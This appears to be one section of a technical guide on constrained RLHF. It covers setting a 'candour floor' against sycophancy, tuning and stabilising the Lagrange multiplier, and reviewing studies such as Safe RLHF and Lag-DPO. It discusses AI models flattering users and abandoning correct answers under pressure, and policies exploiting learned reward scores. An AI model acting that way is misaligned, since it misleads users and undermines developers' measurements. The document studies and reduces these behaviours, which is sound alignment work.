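The easiest rule is to require at least as much candour as in the reference model. This needs no calibrated zero, but it leaves in place any sycophancy the reference model already has. The correction by Shapira and colleagues similarly uses the reference model as the baseline for agreement with false beliefs.

The rule can also let candour decline slowly. Suppose a company compares each new version with the last one and tolerates a drop of 0.01 as measurement noise. After ten versions, average candour could have fallen by 0.1 without a failed check. Comparing every version with the original model prevents this.

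Developers can ask for an improvement instead:

E_π[c] − E₀[c] ≥ Δ,

where E₀ is again the reference model's average. That still leaves the choice of Δ. In an experiment on safety and helpfulness, Latham and Moharrami set the floor 70% of the way from the reference model's average helpfulness score to the greedy policy's. The method worked as intended, with the trained policy missing the floor by only 0.0006 on the training data and meeting it on the test data. But the 70% was simply a setting for the experiment, and they say that the result is "not an externally calibrated welfare floor".

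In the three-reply example, the same rule gives a floor of 0.88, and the model would then give the blunt reply about 40% of the time. A fraction of the available improvement is a poor target when the last part of that improvement comes from harshness.

Developers care whether the replies tell people what they need to know, and they can assess this directly by using human judgement to set an absolute level. This takes more work, and the result depends on who judges. The assessors should not be the people who wrote the messages, because Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such people are especially inclined to favour agreement. The assessors also need to judge enough replies. With 100 at each level, the share judged adequate has a standard error of up to 0.05, so developers should not read much into small differences between neighbouring levels.

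For most assistants, the floor should be the higher of the human level and the reference model's own average. The exception is when assessors already find the reference model needlessly harsh, because some decline in the score may then be an improvement.

### The point where a score stops tracking quality

Another approach is to find the score above which higher scores no longer mean better replies. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) called this a proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Their experiment is small and old by the standards of language-model research, but it is an unusually direct test of the choice of threshold.

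Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The model read part of a conversation and wrote the next line. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the words and phrasing of the model's line matched the line a person had written. The other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as informing or asking a question. They judged quality by averaging several other automatic measures of wording and diversity, as a proxy for human ratings.

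They first trained models to maximize one reward at a time, with no KL penalty. With each reward, quality rose and then fell as the reward kept climbing. The proxy point was the reward value at which quality peaked.

The two rewards influenced each other, so Moskovitz and colleagues also fitted a surface that predicted quality from both scores together. Predicted quality was highest at a different pair of scores from the two peaks found separately, and models trained towards this joint peak did better than models trained towards the separate ones. This suggests that assessors should judge replies from models trained for both candour and support, because replies from a model trained on candour alone could lead them to the wrong level of candour.

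Moskovitz and colleagues then used the proxy points as thresholds. They trained the model to stay as close as possible to the starting model while both rewards reached their thresholds. In one version each reward had to be at least its threshold, and in another it had to equal it. Both versions produced better replies than ordinary training with fixed weights, even though the researchers used ten runs to search for good weights, as many as they had used to find the proxy points.

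The researchers also moved the thresholds 10% down and 10% up in the version with equalities. With lower thresholds, quality improved faster early in training but levelled off below the best result. With higher thresholds, training gave too little weight to the KL objective and pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Both changes made the final replies worse, which is some evidence that a threshold needs fairly careful tuning. The result comes from one dataset and five runs per setting, and no person rated the replies.

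Finding proxy points this way takes many runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues tried to find them in a single run. They chose a pair of thresholds with the Nelder-Mead method, which searches by comparing a small set of candidate points. They then trained the model to reach that pair, measured its quality and used the method to choose another pair. This achieved strong results with much less computation, although one search settled on a point that was better than those nearby but not the best overall. They caution that the range of workable thresholds was small, so the first guesses had a fair chance of being good.

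A team could search for a candour floor in the same way, but people would have to read a new set of replies for each quality measurement. Later papers have mostly let the developer choose the level. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, for example, finds the multiplier for a given limit, and Chittepu and colleagues test whether a model meets a limit the user specifies.

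### Does candour need a ceiling?

Moskovitz and colleagues tested equality constraints because a minimum does not stop a reward from rising past its proxy point. Once a reward meets its minimum, its multiplier can fall to zero, but training on the other goals may keep pushing the reward up. This happened with the intent reward, and they suggest it as a reason the version with minimums performed slightly worse.

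Candour is less likely to overshoot in this way. If the floor binds, it holds average candour at b, just as an equality constraint would. If the floor is slack, supportiveness and candour do not conflict at that level, so there may be nothing to correct.

An equality constraint could even do damage, because it allows a negative multiplier, which would reward the model for withholding its assessment. Suppose developers in the three-reply example required average candour to equal 0.1. Supportiveness training alone gives 0.23, so λ would have to fall to about −0.25, and the model would give the validating reply 88% of the time instead of 72%.

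The main danger of a high floor is harshness, and a limit on average candour does not distinguish harsh replies from clear ones. A better remedy is to give no extra credit for candour beyond an adequate level, which training can do by replacing c(x,y) with min(c(x,y), m), where m is a score that assessors consider fully adequate.

With the cap at m = 0.8, the kind and blunt replies get the same candour score, and the kind one scores higher on supportiveness. With a floor of 0.79 on the average capped score, the assistant gives the blunt reply less than 5% of the time, down from 11%, and mean supportiveness rises from 0.74 to 0.77. The cap must be high enough to preserve important differences in candour, and the floor must be below the cap because the average capped score cannot exceed it. Developers with a reliable score for insults or contempt could also limit that score directly.

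### Leaving a margin for error

Developers can use the lower confidence bound from HC-RLHF's final test to work out how high the measured average must be. With 400 independent held-out replies and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.015. For one-sided 95% confidence that the true average is at least 0.70, the measured average must reach

0.70 + 1.645 × 0.015 ≈ 0.725.

A model whose true average is exactly 0.725 would fail this test about half the time. To pass nine times out of ten, a model needs a true average of about 0.744, so developers should train towards that level.

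The calculation assumes that replies are independent. Four replies to each of 100 messages provide less information than one reply to each of 400 messages. If scores for the same message have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error grows to about 0.024, and the measured average must reach 0.739.

Margins can become expensive. For the stricter floor that HC-RLHF uses during training, Chittepu and colleagues set the factor on the standard deviation to

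K(δ) = 4 · t_B/√B + 2 · t_m/√m,

where B is the batch size, m is the number of test prompts, and t_B and t_m are the matching values from Student's t-distribution. They chose the factors 4 and 2 because these balanced safety and helpfulness well in their experiments. With batches of 512, 400 test replies and the same standard deviation of 0.3, this margin would raise a candour floor of 0.70 to about 0.84 during training. In the three-reply example, the share of blunt replies would increase from 8% to 21%. A larger test set or batch is usually a better purchase than a higher floor.

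Scoring more replies does not correct a biased score. Latham and Moharrami therefore raise the floor by ε, a bound on the error in the learned score. With ε = 0.05, a floor of 0.70 becomes 0.75. Their method returns no model if it cannot find a policy above the raised floor. Such a policy is guaranteed to exist if some policy's true average exceeds the original floor by more than 2ε, which in this example means an average above 0.80. They derive ε for scores with a simple linear form, so developers using a neural network or a language-model judge would have to estimate it from human checks.

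### Tightening the floor between rounds

A team that trains in several rounds can start with a lower floor and raise it later. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues limited average cost to 0 in the first round and to −3 in the second and third. Starting with a looser limit makes sense when the original model would struggle to meet the final one, since each round can make the next limit easier to reach.

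The step from 0 to −3 is larger than it may look. Under their cost model, a reply with a cost of 0 is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, while one with a cost of −3 has only about a 5% chance of being unsafe. For a single reply's candour score, the equivalent step would be from 0.5 to 0.95. In the three-reply example, an average candour score of 0.95 makes three quarters of the replies blunt.

Each round used a new cost model, so a threshold of −3 may not have been equally strict in the second and third. A team that retrains its candour score should recalibrate it and repeat the human judgements before moving the floor. Otherwise it can't tell whether a higher floor requires more candour or only reflects a change in the scale.

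## Updating the multiplier and keeping it stable

Once developers have chosen the floor, they need a rule for updating λ during training. A poor rule can push λ far higher than necessary, or make λ and candour oscillate throughout the run. Most of the evidence on such rules comes from harmlessness training and simulated robots, and none of the experiments below measured candour.

### One training step

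A typical training step with a candour floor has five parts:

1. Draw a batch of messages and generate replies with the current policy.
2. Score every reply for supportiveness and candour.
3. Subtract the average candour score from the floor. The result is the shortfall s, which is negative when candour is above the floor.
4. Update the policy so that replies with better combined scores become more likely.
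5. Raise λ if s is positive and lower it if s is negative.

The policy update relies on each reply's advantage, which is its score minus the policy's expected score for that message. If A_r is the advantage in supportiveness and A_c the advantage in candour, the mixed advantage in Safe RLHF's form is

A = (A_r + λ · A_c)/(1 + λ).

Suppose the floor is 0.4, λ is 0.2, and the policy averages 0.9 for supportiveness and 0.35 for candour on the message about the blocked friend. The validating reply scores 1.0 for supportiveness and 0 for candour, which gives it a mixed advantage of about +0.025. The kind reply scores 0.8 on both and has a mixed advantage of about −0.008. Apart from the KL penalty, training therefore favours the validating reply, even though candour is below the floor. If the shortfall stays at 0.05 and each update adds half of it to λ, λ reaches 0.3 after four steps. The validating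 reply's advantage is then about −0.004 and the kind reply's is about +0.027, so training favours the kind reply.

Moskovitz and colleagues point out that changing the multipliers changes the expected combined score of a fixed policy. A network trained to predict that score would be out of date after every change to λ. Safe RLHF avoids this problem by estimating the two advantages separately and then mixing them.

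Dai and colleagues also split the KL penalty evenly between the reward and the cost. When they divide the total by 1 + λ, the penalty keeps a constant weight of β/2, while the two scores become a weighted average. The constant penalty weight limits how much raising λ can increase candour. In the three-reply example, with a constant KL weight of 0.2, average candour would approach only 0.94 as λ grew. A floor of 0.95 could not be met, although the undivided objective reaches it at λ = 4.1.

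### Two rules for updating λ

In terms of the shortfall, the plain projected update from earlier is

λ ← max(0, λ + η · s),

where η is the step size. With a constant shortfall, λ rises by the same amount at every step.

Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of λ instead:

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · s.

Updating ln λ instead of λ keeps λ positive without a max operation. The extra factor of λ comes from the chain rule, since a small change in ln λ changes λ in proportion to its current size. Dai and colleagues started λ at 1 in the first and third rounds and at 0.5 in the second. They set α to 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 in the next two, and estimated the shortfall from a moving average of the cost model's outputs.

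For small steps, the Safe RLHF rule behaves like the plain update with a step size of αλ². With α = 0.04, that step size is 0.0001 when λ is 0.05, 0.04 when λ is 1, and 1.0 when λ is 5. The multiplier therefore reacts very slowly when small and very quickly when large.

A constant shortfall makes the difference clear. Treating the steps as continuous gives dλ/dt = α · s · λ², whose solution is

1/λ(t) = 1/λ(0) − α · s · t.

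With s = 1, α = 0.04 and a starting λ of 1, the right-hand side reaches zero at step 25, where λ becomes infinite. The actual rule updates λ in discrete steps, so it takes slightly longer. λ is about 18 at step 25, 176 at step 27 and 200,000 at step 28. From a starting λ of 0.05, the same shortfall takes about 475 steps to bring λ back to 1.

The table compares this update with the plain one and with ln λ ← ln λ + α · s, which drops the extra factor of λ. All three use a step size of 0.04 and a constant shortfall of 1.

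| Update | Steps from λ = 0.05 to λ = 1 | λ after 25 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain projected | 24 | 2.0 |
| Logarithmic, without the factor of λ | 75 | 2.7 |
| Safe RLHF, continuous approximation | 475 | infinite |

A constant shortfall is an extreme case, because candour normally rises with λ. It describes training with an infeasible floor or a period when the policy responds slowly. Slow recovery may be the more common problem. If candour is above the floor early in training, λ shrinks, and it may stay too small to matter for a long time after supportiveness training pushes candour below the floor. A shortfall of 1 is possible only on an unbounded scale like Safe RLHF's raw cost. With a candour score between 0 and 1, a shortfall of 0.1 is already large, and λ would need about 4,750 steps at that shortfall to climb from 0.05 to 1.

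A lower limit on λ would shorten this recovery. From 0.2, λ would need 100 steps to reach 1 at a shortfall of 1, compared with 475 from 0.05. But λ would then keep pushing candour up a little even when it was already above the floor. Dropping the extra factor of λ is simpler and also prevents λ from becoming infinite in a finite number of steps.

The Safe RLHF paper lists neither a cap on λ nor a delay before its first update, but the launch script from PKU-Alignment, the group behind Safe RLHF, has settings for both. One copy of the script, saved with another user's training run, caps λ at 5, sets the delay to zero, uses an α of 0.1 and averages cost over a window of 128. That user may have changed the values, so the copy does not show whether the published models had a cap. In the example that starts from λ = 1 with α = 0.04, a cap of 5 would stop the growth at step 21, and candour would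 then have five sixths of the weight in the mixed advantage.

### Why λ and candour oscillate

In the example with the blocked friend, λ reached 0.3 while candour was still below the floor of 0.4. With β = 0.2, the right multiplier for that floor is about 0.23. The plain update keeps raising λ until candour reaches the floor, by which time λ is too high. Candour then rises past the floor, and λ falls until candour has dropped back to it. By then λ is too low, so candour falls below the floor and the cycle repeats.

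*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains this in terms of control engineering. The plain update adds up past shortfalls, which engineers call integral control. In candour training, a badly tuned integral controller would make both candour and λ oscillate, with λ peaking a quarter of a cycle after candour reached its lowest point.

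In their paper on optimistic primal-dual training, Li and colleagues use a bilinear problem to show how such swings can grow. With one variable on each side, let x be the policy's distance from the solution and y the multiplier's. Both use step size α, and σ measures how strongly each affects the other:

x ← x + ασ · y
y ← y − ασ · x

Squaring and adding the two new values gives (1 + (ασ)²)(x² + y²), so every step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + (ασ)²). With ασ = 0.1, the distance grows by only 0.5% per step, but after 500 steps it has grown about twelvefold. The pair spirals outwards, completing a cycle roughly every 63 steps.

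The cycle grows because training updates λ and the policy using each other's old values. If training updated λ first and then used the new λ to update the policy on the same batch, the cycle in this example would stay the same size. This change only swaps the last two parts of the training step, so it requires no extra replies.

### How far the KL penalty helps

The bilinear problem is a worst case, because nothing in it pulls the policy back towards the solution. In candour training, the KL penalty does this. If it removes a fraction d of the policy's deviation at each step, the swings change by a factor of about

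√(1 − d + (ασ)²)

per step. With ασ = 0.1, any d above 1% is enough to make them shrink. With d = 5%, they shrink by about 2% per step and soon disappear.

Old measurements have the opposite effect. If the shortfall used to update λ is four steps out of date, d has to be about 5% instead of 1% to stop the swings from growing. A simple average over the last nine steps has about the same lag, because its data are four steps old on average. Noisy measurements keep pushing λ and the policy away from the solution, so some movement remains even when the KL penalty is strong enough. A long moving average reduces the noise but increases the lag, so scoring more replies per step is usually better if the budget allows.

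Li and colleagues also built a small example with a KL penalty in which the plain update still fails. In candour terms, the model has two possible replies to one message. The validating reply gets a supportiveness reward of 1 and the candid one gets 0. The floor limits the validating reply to 30% of the time, the rate at which the reference model gives it, so the best policy is the reference model. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier, the plain updates never converged to it.

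The failure follows from how strongly candour responds to λ. That rate, as before, is V/β, where V is the average variance of the candour score among replies to the same message. Near the solution, with accurate and current measurements, the swings die out if

η · V/β < 1.

Each change in λ should eventually correct less than the whole shortfall. In this example, V is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and V/β is 4.2, so a multiplier step size of 0.6 would eventually correct about 2.5 times the shortfall. A step size below about 0.24 would have been stable.

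For the three-reply example with a floor of 0.4 and β = 0.2, V/β is about 0.8, so the limit on η is about 1.2. The formula assumes that training can adjust the probability of each reply directly. Real training needs a much smaller step because of lag, noise and the limits of a neural network. Even so, developers who halve β should expect to reduce η by at least half. Under the Safe RLHF rule, the effective step size grows with the square of λ, so a setting that is stable at λ = 1 can become unstable at λ = 5.

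### The last model matters, not the average

With suitable step sizes, the average of the policies produced during training can approach the solution even if the latest policy keeps circling it. Many theoretical guarantees for Lagrangian methods apply to such averages. Moskovitz and colleagues, for example, cite one for the average state-action distribution and the average multiplier.

Meeting the candour floor on average over a training run is little help to someone who wants to release a single model. Suppose candour swings between 0.2 and 0.6. Its average over the run meets a floor of 0.4, but the last model may score 0.2. Developers could reproduce the average by keeping every version and choosing one at random for each message, but this is impractical and would still give many users an evasive model. Averaging the versions' weights does not solve the problem either, because the resulting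 network does not generally reproduce their average behaviour.

Guaranteed convergence can also be slow. Moskovitz and colleagues cite a result for general policies in which the bound on average constraint violation shrinks with the number of updates K, in proportion to 1/K^(1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many updates.

If a run oscillates, a team can save checkpoints and release one that meets the floor on held-out messages. This is a sensible fallback, but it is better to make the training settle, because testing many checkpoints makes it more likely that one passes by luck, and the next run may not produce a good one.

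### Smaller steps, less momentum and a cap

The easiest remedy is to reduce η, which needs no new code but makes the multiplier react slowly. In Li and colleagues' small example, the swings would die out at a step size below 0.24, but avoiding them altogether would require one of about 0.002. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs have relied on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, and that training can then produce many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. Nobody uses the intermediate models of an assistant in training, so these violations are acceptable as long as the run is long enough for λ to catch up.

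Developers should also avoid momentum in the optimizer that updates λ. Momentum combines the current shortfall with past ones, so λ can keep rising after candour has reached the floor. With a momentum of 0.9, the shortfalls that contribute to an update have a weighted average age of nine steps.

A cap on λ limits the damage from a runaway multiplier or a faulty candour score. It does not remove the cause of oscillation, and λ may simply swing between the cap and zero. It must also be higher than the multiplier the floor requires, or training will stop short of the floor. Latham and Moharrami's bound on the optimal multiplier gives a safe place for the cap. Li and colleagues derive another:

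λ* ≤ (2/ξ) · (R_max + β · log(1/p_min)),

where ξ is the slack, R_max is the largest possible score in absolute value, and p_min is the lowest probability that the reference model gives any reply. They note that restricting λ to this range does not exclude the solution. For real replies, though, the bound is too loose to help much. A 200-token reply can easily have a probability of e^(−400). With ξ = 0.2, R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound would be at least 410. A cap two or three times the value estimated from sampled replies is more practical, provided that developers check whether λ stays at the cap.

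The right step size also depends on the scales of the two scores. If a new supportiveness model gives rewards twice as large, λ has to change twice as much. Stooke and colleagues introduced a correction for this, and *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) also uses it. The correction rescales the constraint's gradient, the direction in which the policy would change to improve the candour score, to match the size of the reward's gradient. The two goals then have equal influence on the policy at λ = 1. This makes values of λ easier to compare across runs, although estimating both gradients' sizes for a large language model takes some extra computation.

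### Responding to the current shortfall

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard method in engineering, adds two terms to the running total of past shortfalls. For candour, the update is

λ = max(0, K_P · s + K_I · I + K_D · D).

Here I is the running total of shortfalls, which cannot go below zero, and D is the amount by which average candour has fallen since the last measurement, or zero if it has risen. The proportional term, K_P · s, reacts to the current shortfall and shrinks as soon as candour begins to recover. The derivative term reacts to falling candour even before it reaches the floor. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term.

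Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term adds damping to the equations of motion. Near the solution, it has much the same effect on the swings as increasing β by K_P · V. Unlike a larger β, it does not change the final policy, because the shortfall is zero at the solution. In Li and colleagues' small example, a K_P of about 0.5 would be enough to make the swings shrink.

The derivative term is riskier. Stooke and colleagues warn that it may be prone to instability. It depends on the difference between two noisy averages, and with candour scores from small batches, much of that difference would be due to chance.

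Stooke and colleagues tested PID control on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with limits on hazardous behaviour, and reported the best results on that benchmark at the time. On one task, the level of hazardous behaviour and the multiplier oscillated throughout training with the plain method. PID control damped these oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

A larger, more recent comparison by Spoor and colleagues is less favourable. It used 2,480 training runs on eight simulated-robot tasks to compare the plain update, a proportional-integral version without the derivative term, and a fixed multiplier chosen from a sweep of 25 values. Each task had two cost limits, giving 16 comparisons. Among the methods that met the limit on average, the plain update did best in seven comparisons, the proportional-integral version in six and the fixed multiplier in two. No method met the limit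 in the remaining comparison. The plain update exceeded the limit in four comparisons, and the other two methods each exceeded it in seven.

Proportional control may still be useful despite these results. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting for it, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001, and results varied widely between repeated runs. The tasks also involve long sequences of movements, unlike writing a single reply. The study does undermine the idea that switching to PID control reliably improves training without tuning. For a candour floor, the proportional term is worth adding if the logs show regular swings, but there is little reason to start with the derivative term.

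### Optimistic updates

An optimistic update anticipates where the other side is heading. Li and colleagues' full method first predicts the next policy and the next multiplier, then makes the actual update using those predictions. In their language-model experiment, they describe the prediction only for the multiplier. They replaced the latest gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1), which assumes that the most recent change will continue, and applied this to ln λ. For the plain update, the equivalent is

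λ ← max(0, λ + η · (2s_t − s_(t−1))).

If candour has started to recover, the shortfall s_t is smaller than s_(t−1), and λ rises less than it otherwise would. As long as λ stays above zero, this update is the same as proportional-integral control with K_P and K_I both equal to η, so it damps the swings for the same reason. It adds almost no overhead, since training only needs to store one earlier shortfall.

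The theory for this method is stronger than for the plain update because it covers the last model. Li and colleagues prove that, when training can choose any probabilities for the replies, the latest policy and multiplier approach the solution at a geometric rate. The proof requires Slater's condition, bounded scores, suitable step sizes and a reference model that gives every possible reply at least some minimum probability. For policies with a limited set of parameters, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on errors in the updates and on the smallest reply probability. That probability is tiny for long replies, so the theorem gives little indication of how close a real assistant would get.

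Li and colleagues tested the method on the same Alpaca-7B model as Safe RLHF, using Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models. They deliberately used large steps to make the standard method unstable. The multiplier's step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, and the policy's learning rate was about five times higher. With these settings, the optimistic version met the safety limit and scored better than the standard one on both helpfulness and safety.

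That is evidence of greater tolerance for large steps, but not of an advantage at ordinary settings. The evaluation used the same kinds of learned scores that guided training, so people may not have noticed the difference. Switching would gain little for a team whose run is already stable, but a team that sees regular swings could try this method, which adds no new constant to tune, before PID control.

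### Finding the multiplier first or keeping it fixed

Developers can also avoid changing λ and the policy at the same time by minimizing the dual function to find λ before they train the policy. According to Li and colleagues, a one-shot method that Huang and colleagues published in 2024 does this. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a similar search on sampled replies.

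Such a search has no cycle between policy and multiplier, but the λ it finds is correct only for the ideal policy. A trained network may have less candour than the formula predicts at the same λ, and a fixed-λ run will not correct the difference. Developers have to measure the finished model's candour and adjust λ if it falls below the floor.

Some methods instead train the policy almost to completion before each change to λ. Li and colleagues point out that this reduces the interference between the two updates but takes a lot of computation. Each new λ requires another long stretch of training, after which the policy is still only approximately optimal.

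Primal-dual DPO, the method Du and colleagues used for harmlessness, still alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier. Li and colleagues therefore group it with Safe RLHF among methods that lack a guarantee for the last model. Primal-dual DPO's good results suggest that instability need not be serious in practice, especially when training starts from a model already trained with a sensible fixed multiplier.

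*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, by Pandit and colleagues, uses a fixed penalty, so it has no multiplier that could oscillate. Near the floor, however, a noisy average can switch the penalty on and off between batches, so developers still need small policy updates and enough replies per batch. L3Ms, by Dhillon and colleagues, uses a relaxed logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows as the policy approaches the limit. Li and colleagues say this barrier also avoids the oscillation. Stooke and colleagues object that barrier methods in reinforcement learning give slightly suboptimal solutions and that the barrier's strength must be tuned.

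The plain projected update is a reasonable choice for a first candour run, with a small step, no momentum, a short averaging window and a cap. Developers can estimate a starting value for λ from sampled replies, which shortens the early period when λ is far from its final value. As Stooke and colleagues note, λ will move away from even a perfect starting value because the policy is only partly trained at each step. If regular swings remain after developers reduce the step size, they can next try an optimistic or proportional term.

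### Reading the training logs

Developers should plot λ, average candour, average supportiveness and KL divergence against the training step, with separate λ and candour curves for each group that has its own floor. They should plot candour for each batch as well as its moving average, because smoothing can hide noise and lag. Any one of these curves can mislead on its own. For example, a λ of 2 could mean that λ has settled at the right balance or that it is still rising towards the cap.

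| What the logs show | Likely meaning | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| λ is steady above zero, candour stays near the floor, and supportiveness and KL level off | The floor is binding and training has settled | Nothing; test the model on held-out messages and save λ for repeat runs |
| λ falls to zero, or close to it under a logarithmic rule, and candour stays above the floor | The floor is slack | Compare with a model trained on supportiveness alone, then decide whether the floor is high enough |
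| λ and candour rise and fall in regular waves, with λ peaking about a quarter of a cycle after candour's lowest point | λ is changing too fast or using old measurements | Reduce η, remove momentum and shorten the averaging window; then add an optimistic or proportional term |
| λ jumps up and down without a regular cycle, and so does batch candour | The candour estimate is too noisy | Score more replies per step or reduce η |
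| Candour stays below the floor while λ remains close to zero | λ is recovering too slowly, as the Safe RLHF rule can cause | Use the plain update, drop the extra factor of λ or set a lower limit on λ |
| λ keeps rising or stays at its cap, while candour levels off below the floor | The floor may be infeasible, the cap may be too low, or the replies to each message may hardly differ in candour | Check the best candour score among many sampled replies; then raise the cap, lower the floor or fine-tune on candid examples |
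| λ shoots up, candour overshoots the floor, supportiveness drops sharply and KL jumps | λ has become too large and is dominating training | Return to an earlier checkpoint, reduce η, cap λ and divide the mixed advantage by 1 + λ |
| λ and candour are steady, but KL keeps rising | The policy is still moving away from the reference model, perhaps by exploiting one of the scores | Have people read recent replies; increase β or stop earlier if quality has fallen |

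## Experiments that train empathy and resistance to sycophancy together

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of a candour floor, which would train a model online by scoring new replies as the model writes them. In the closest experiment, *Dual Optimal* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models offline, on a fixed set of replies, for both empathy and resistance to sycophancy. It compared constrained methods with a fixed-weight one. Both qualities often improved together, but the measurements are too uncertain to establish which method works best.

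### Replies that fail one quality

Wang and colleagues want an assistant to have four qualities, which they group into "dignity" and "peer". The dignity qualities are anti-sycophancy (A), which means pushing back on a flawed premise with evidence, and trustworthiness (T), which means admitting uncertainty and suggesting ways to check a claim. The peer qualities are empathy (E), which means acknowledging feelings without judging the user, and creativity (C), which means giving original, well-organized help. Candour overlaps most with anti-sycophancy, and empathy in this scheme is closer to acknowledgement than to endorsement.

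Their dataset, PersonaKnob, has 1,331 training examples and 220 test examples. Each example contains a message that calls for two, three or four of the qualities, a reference reply that shows all of them, and one negative reply per quality that fails only on that quality. For the user who blocked her friend, the kind and candid reply could be the reference. A warm "You were right to block her" would fail on A, the blunt reply would fail on E, and a reply that claimed to know why the friend was late would fail on T.

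The reference and the sycophantic reply should be equally warm, like the matched replies for training a candour score. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the examples, and a smaller model and four graduate students checked them. In a later audit, a human annotator judged that 4.9% of the sampled examples had a weak negative reply, such as one that failed on several qualities at once.

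PersonaKnob may still teach too much disagreement. The instructions for writing messages that test A require each one to invite a sycophantic reply, so the data may include few users who are right.

### One multiplier for each quality

Wang and colleagues' method, Lag-DPO, computes a separate DPO loss for each quality d:

L_d = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y_d⁻|x)/π₀(y_d⁻|x))]).

Here y⁺ is the reference reply and y_d⁻ is the reply that fails quality d. The loss falls as training makes the reference reply more likely relative to the negative one. Each loss should stay at or below a tolerance ε_d, and each has its own multiplier. The full objective, which training minimizes over the policy, is

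Σ_d (1 + λ_d) · L_d − Σ_d λ_d · ε_d.

After each batch, every multiplier λ_d follows the plain projected update, with L_d − ε_d as the shortfall and a cap on its value. Wang and colleagues set every tolerance to 0.5, the step size η to 0.01 and the cap to 10. The algorithm listing in their appendix instead counts only violations, so a multiplier can rise but never fall, and a quality that was difficult early in training keeps its extra weight.

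Lag-DPO differs from a candour floor in two ways. First, it has no main objective for the constraints to limit. Every loss has a weight of at least 1, so training keeps improving a quality even after that quality meets its tolerance.

Second, the constraint applies to a preference loss instead of the candour of the model's own replies. If every pair had the same loss, a tolerance of 0.5 would require the odds of the reference reply against the negative one to rise by a factor of e^(0.433/β), which is about 8.7 at β = 0.2. A model that was initially 90 times as likely to write the validating reply as the candid one could meet that tolerance and still favour the validating reply by about ten to one.

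### How Wang and colleagues scored the models

Two language-model judges answered three yes-or-no questions about each quality. For A, they asked whether the reply avoided blind agreement, whether it mentioned at least one risk or alternative view, and whether it corrected a mistake or asked a sceptical question. A reply that simply agreed with a user who was right could fail the last two questions.

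Wang and colleagues then fitted a Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing that separates a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. For each quality, it gives the probability P of a "yes" as

log(P/(1 − P)) = θ − γ − δ − φ,

where θ is the quality of the reply, γ the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of the rubric question and φ the difficulty of the user's message. A model's score is its average θ, so higher is better and zero has no special meaning for candour.

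The size of these scores is hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues tested five existing models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a dignity score of 4.54. That score implies passing about 99% of questions of average difficulty, but the model passed only 66% of the dignity questions. A likely reason is that each θ is estimated from six answers, so a reply that passes or fails all six gets an extreme value, which has a large effect on the average.

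### Constrained and fixed-weight training compared

The Safe RLHF baseline in this study is structured almost like a candour floor, because it maximizes peer (E and C) with dignity (A and T) as the constraint. Wang and colleagues weighted the four qualities equally in the fixed-weight baseline, MODPO, which is a multi-objective version of DPO. Multi-negative DPO averages the four losses without multipliers.

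| Base model | Method | A | T | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | −2.78 | −2.52 | 2.94 | 0.48 |
| | Multi-negative DPO | −4.81 | −6.58 | 3.19 | 5.00 |
| | MODPO | 3.21 | 2.48 | −0.91 | 2.75 |
| | Safe RLHF | 4.22 | −1.11 | 4.20 | −1.28 |
| | Lag-DPO | 4.98 | 2.16 | 4.43 | 3.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 1.94 | −2.42 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| | Multi-negative DPO | 15.20 | −3.35 | 3.82 | 2.16 |
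| | MODPO | 6.87 | 1.74 | 4.10 | 3.12 |
| | Safe RLHF | 4.46 | 12.30 | 3.82 | 3.47 |
| | Lag-DPO | 14.54 | 13.05 | 4.89 | 3.98 |

The Safe RLHF results are encouraging for the idea of a floor, because empathy and anti-sycophancy rose together on both models. On Llama, however, trustworthiness improved but stayed negative, and creativity fell below its starting level. Average dignity rose from −2.65 to 1.55, so if the constraint applied to the average, the gain in anti-sycophancy could make up for the weaker trustworthiness. Average peer, which training was supposed to maximize, fell from 1.71 to 1.46.

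MODPO had the opposite problem on Llama, where it raised the other three qualities but lowered empathy from 2.94 to −0.91. On Qwen it improved all four and scored higher than Safe RLHF on A and E. The comparison favours the constrained baseline, since Wang and colleagues tuned its constraint margins on validation data but describe no similar search for MODPO's weights.

Of these methods, only Lag-DPO finished above zero on every quality for Llama. On Qwen, its scores for A and T are near the ceiling, where Rasch estimates are least certain, and both have standard errors of about 1. Those errors describe uncertainty in the ratings. Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random seeds, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

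### Results on other tests

Wang and colleagues also tested the Qwen models on SycophancyEval, where a user disputes the correct answer to a factual question. The starting model switched to the user's wrong answer 87.2% of the time. Lag-DPO reduced this to 54.2%. The rate was 87.8% with Safe RLHF, 96.2% with MODPO, and 89.4% with multi-negative DPO, which had the highest A score (15.20).

A high A score is weak evidence that a model will hold to a correct answer. PersonaKnob mostly tests pushback in advice and similar tasks, so the skill may not carry over to factual disputes. The judges may also reward replies that mention a risk even when the model would give in under pressure.

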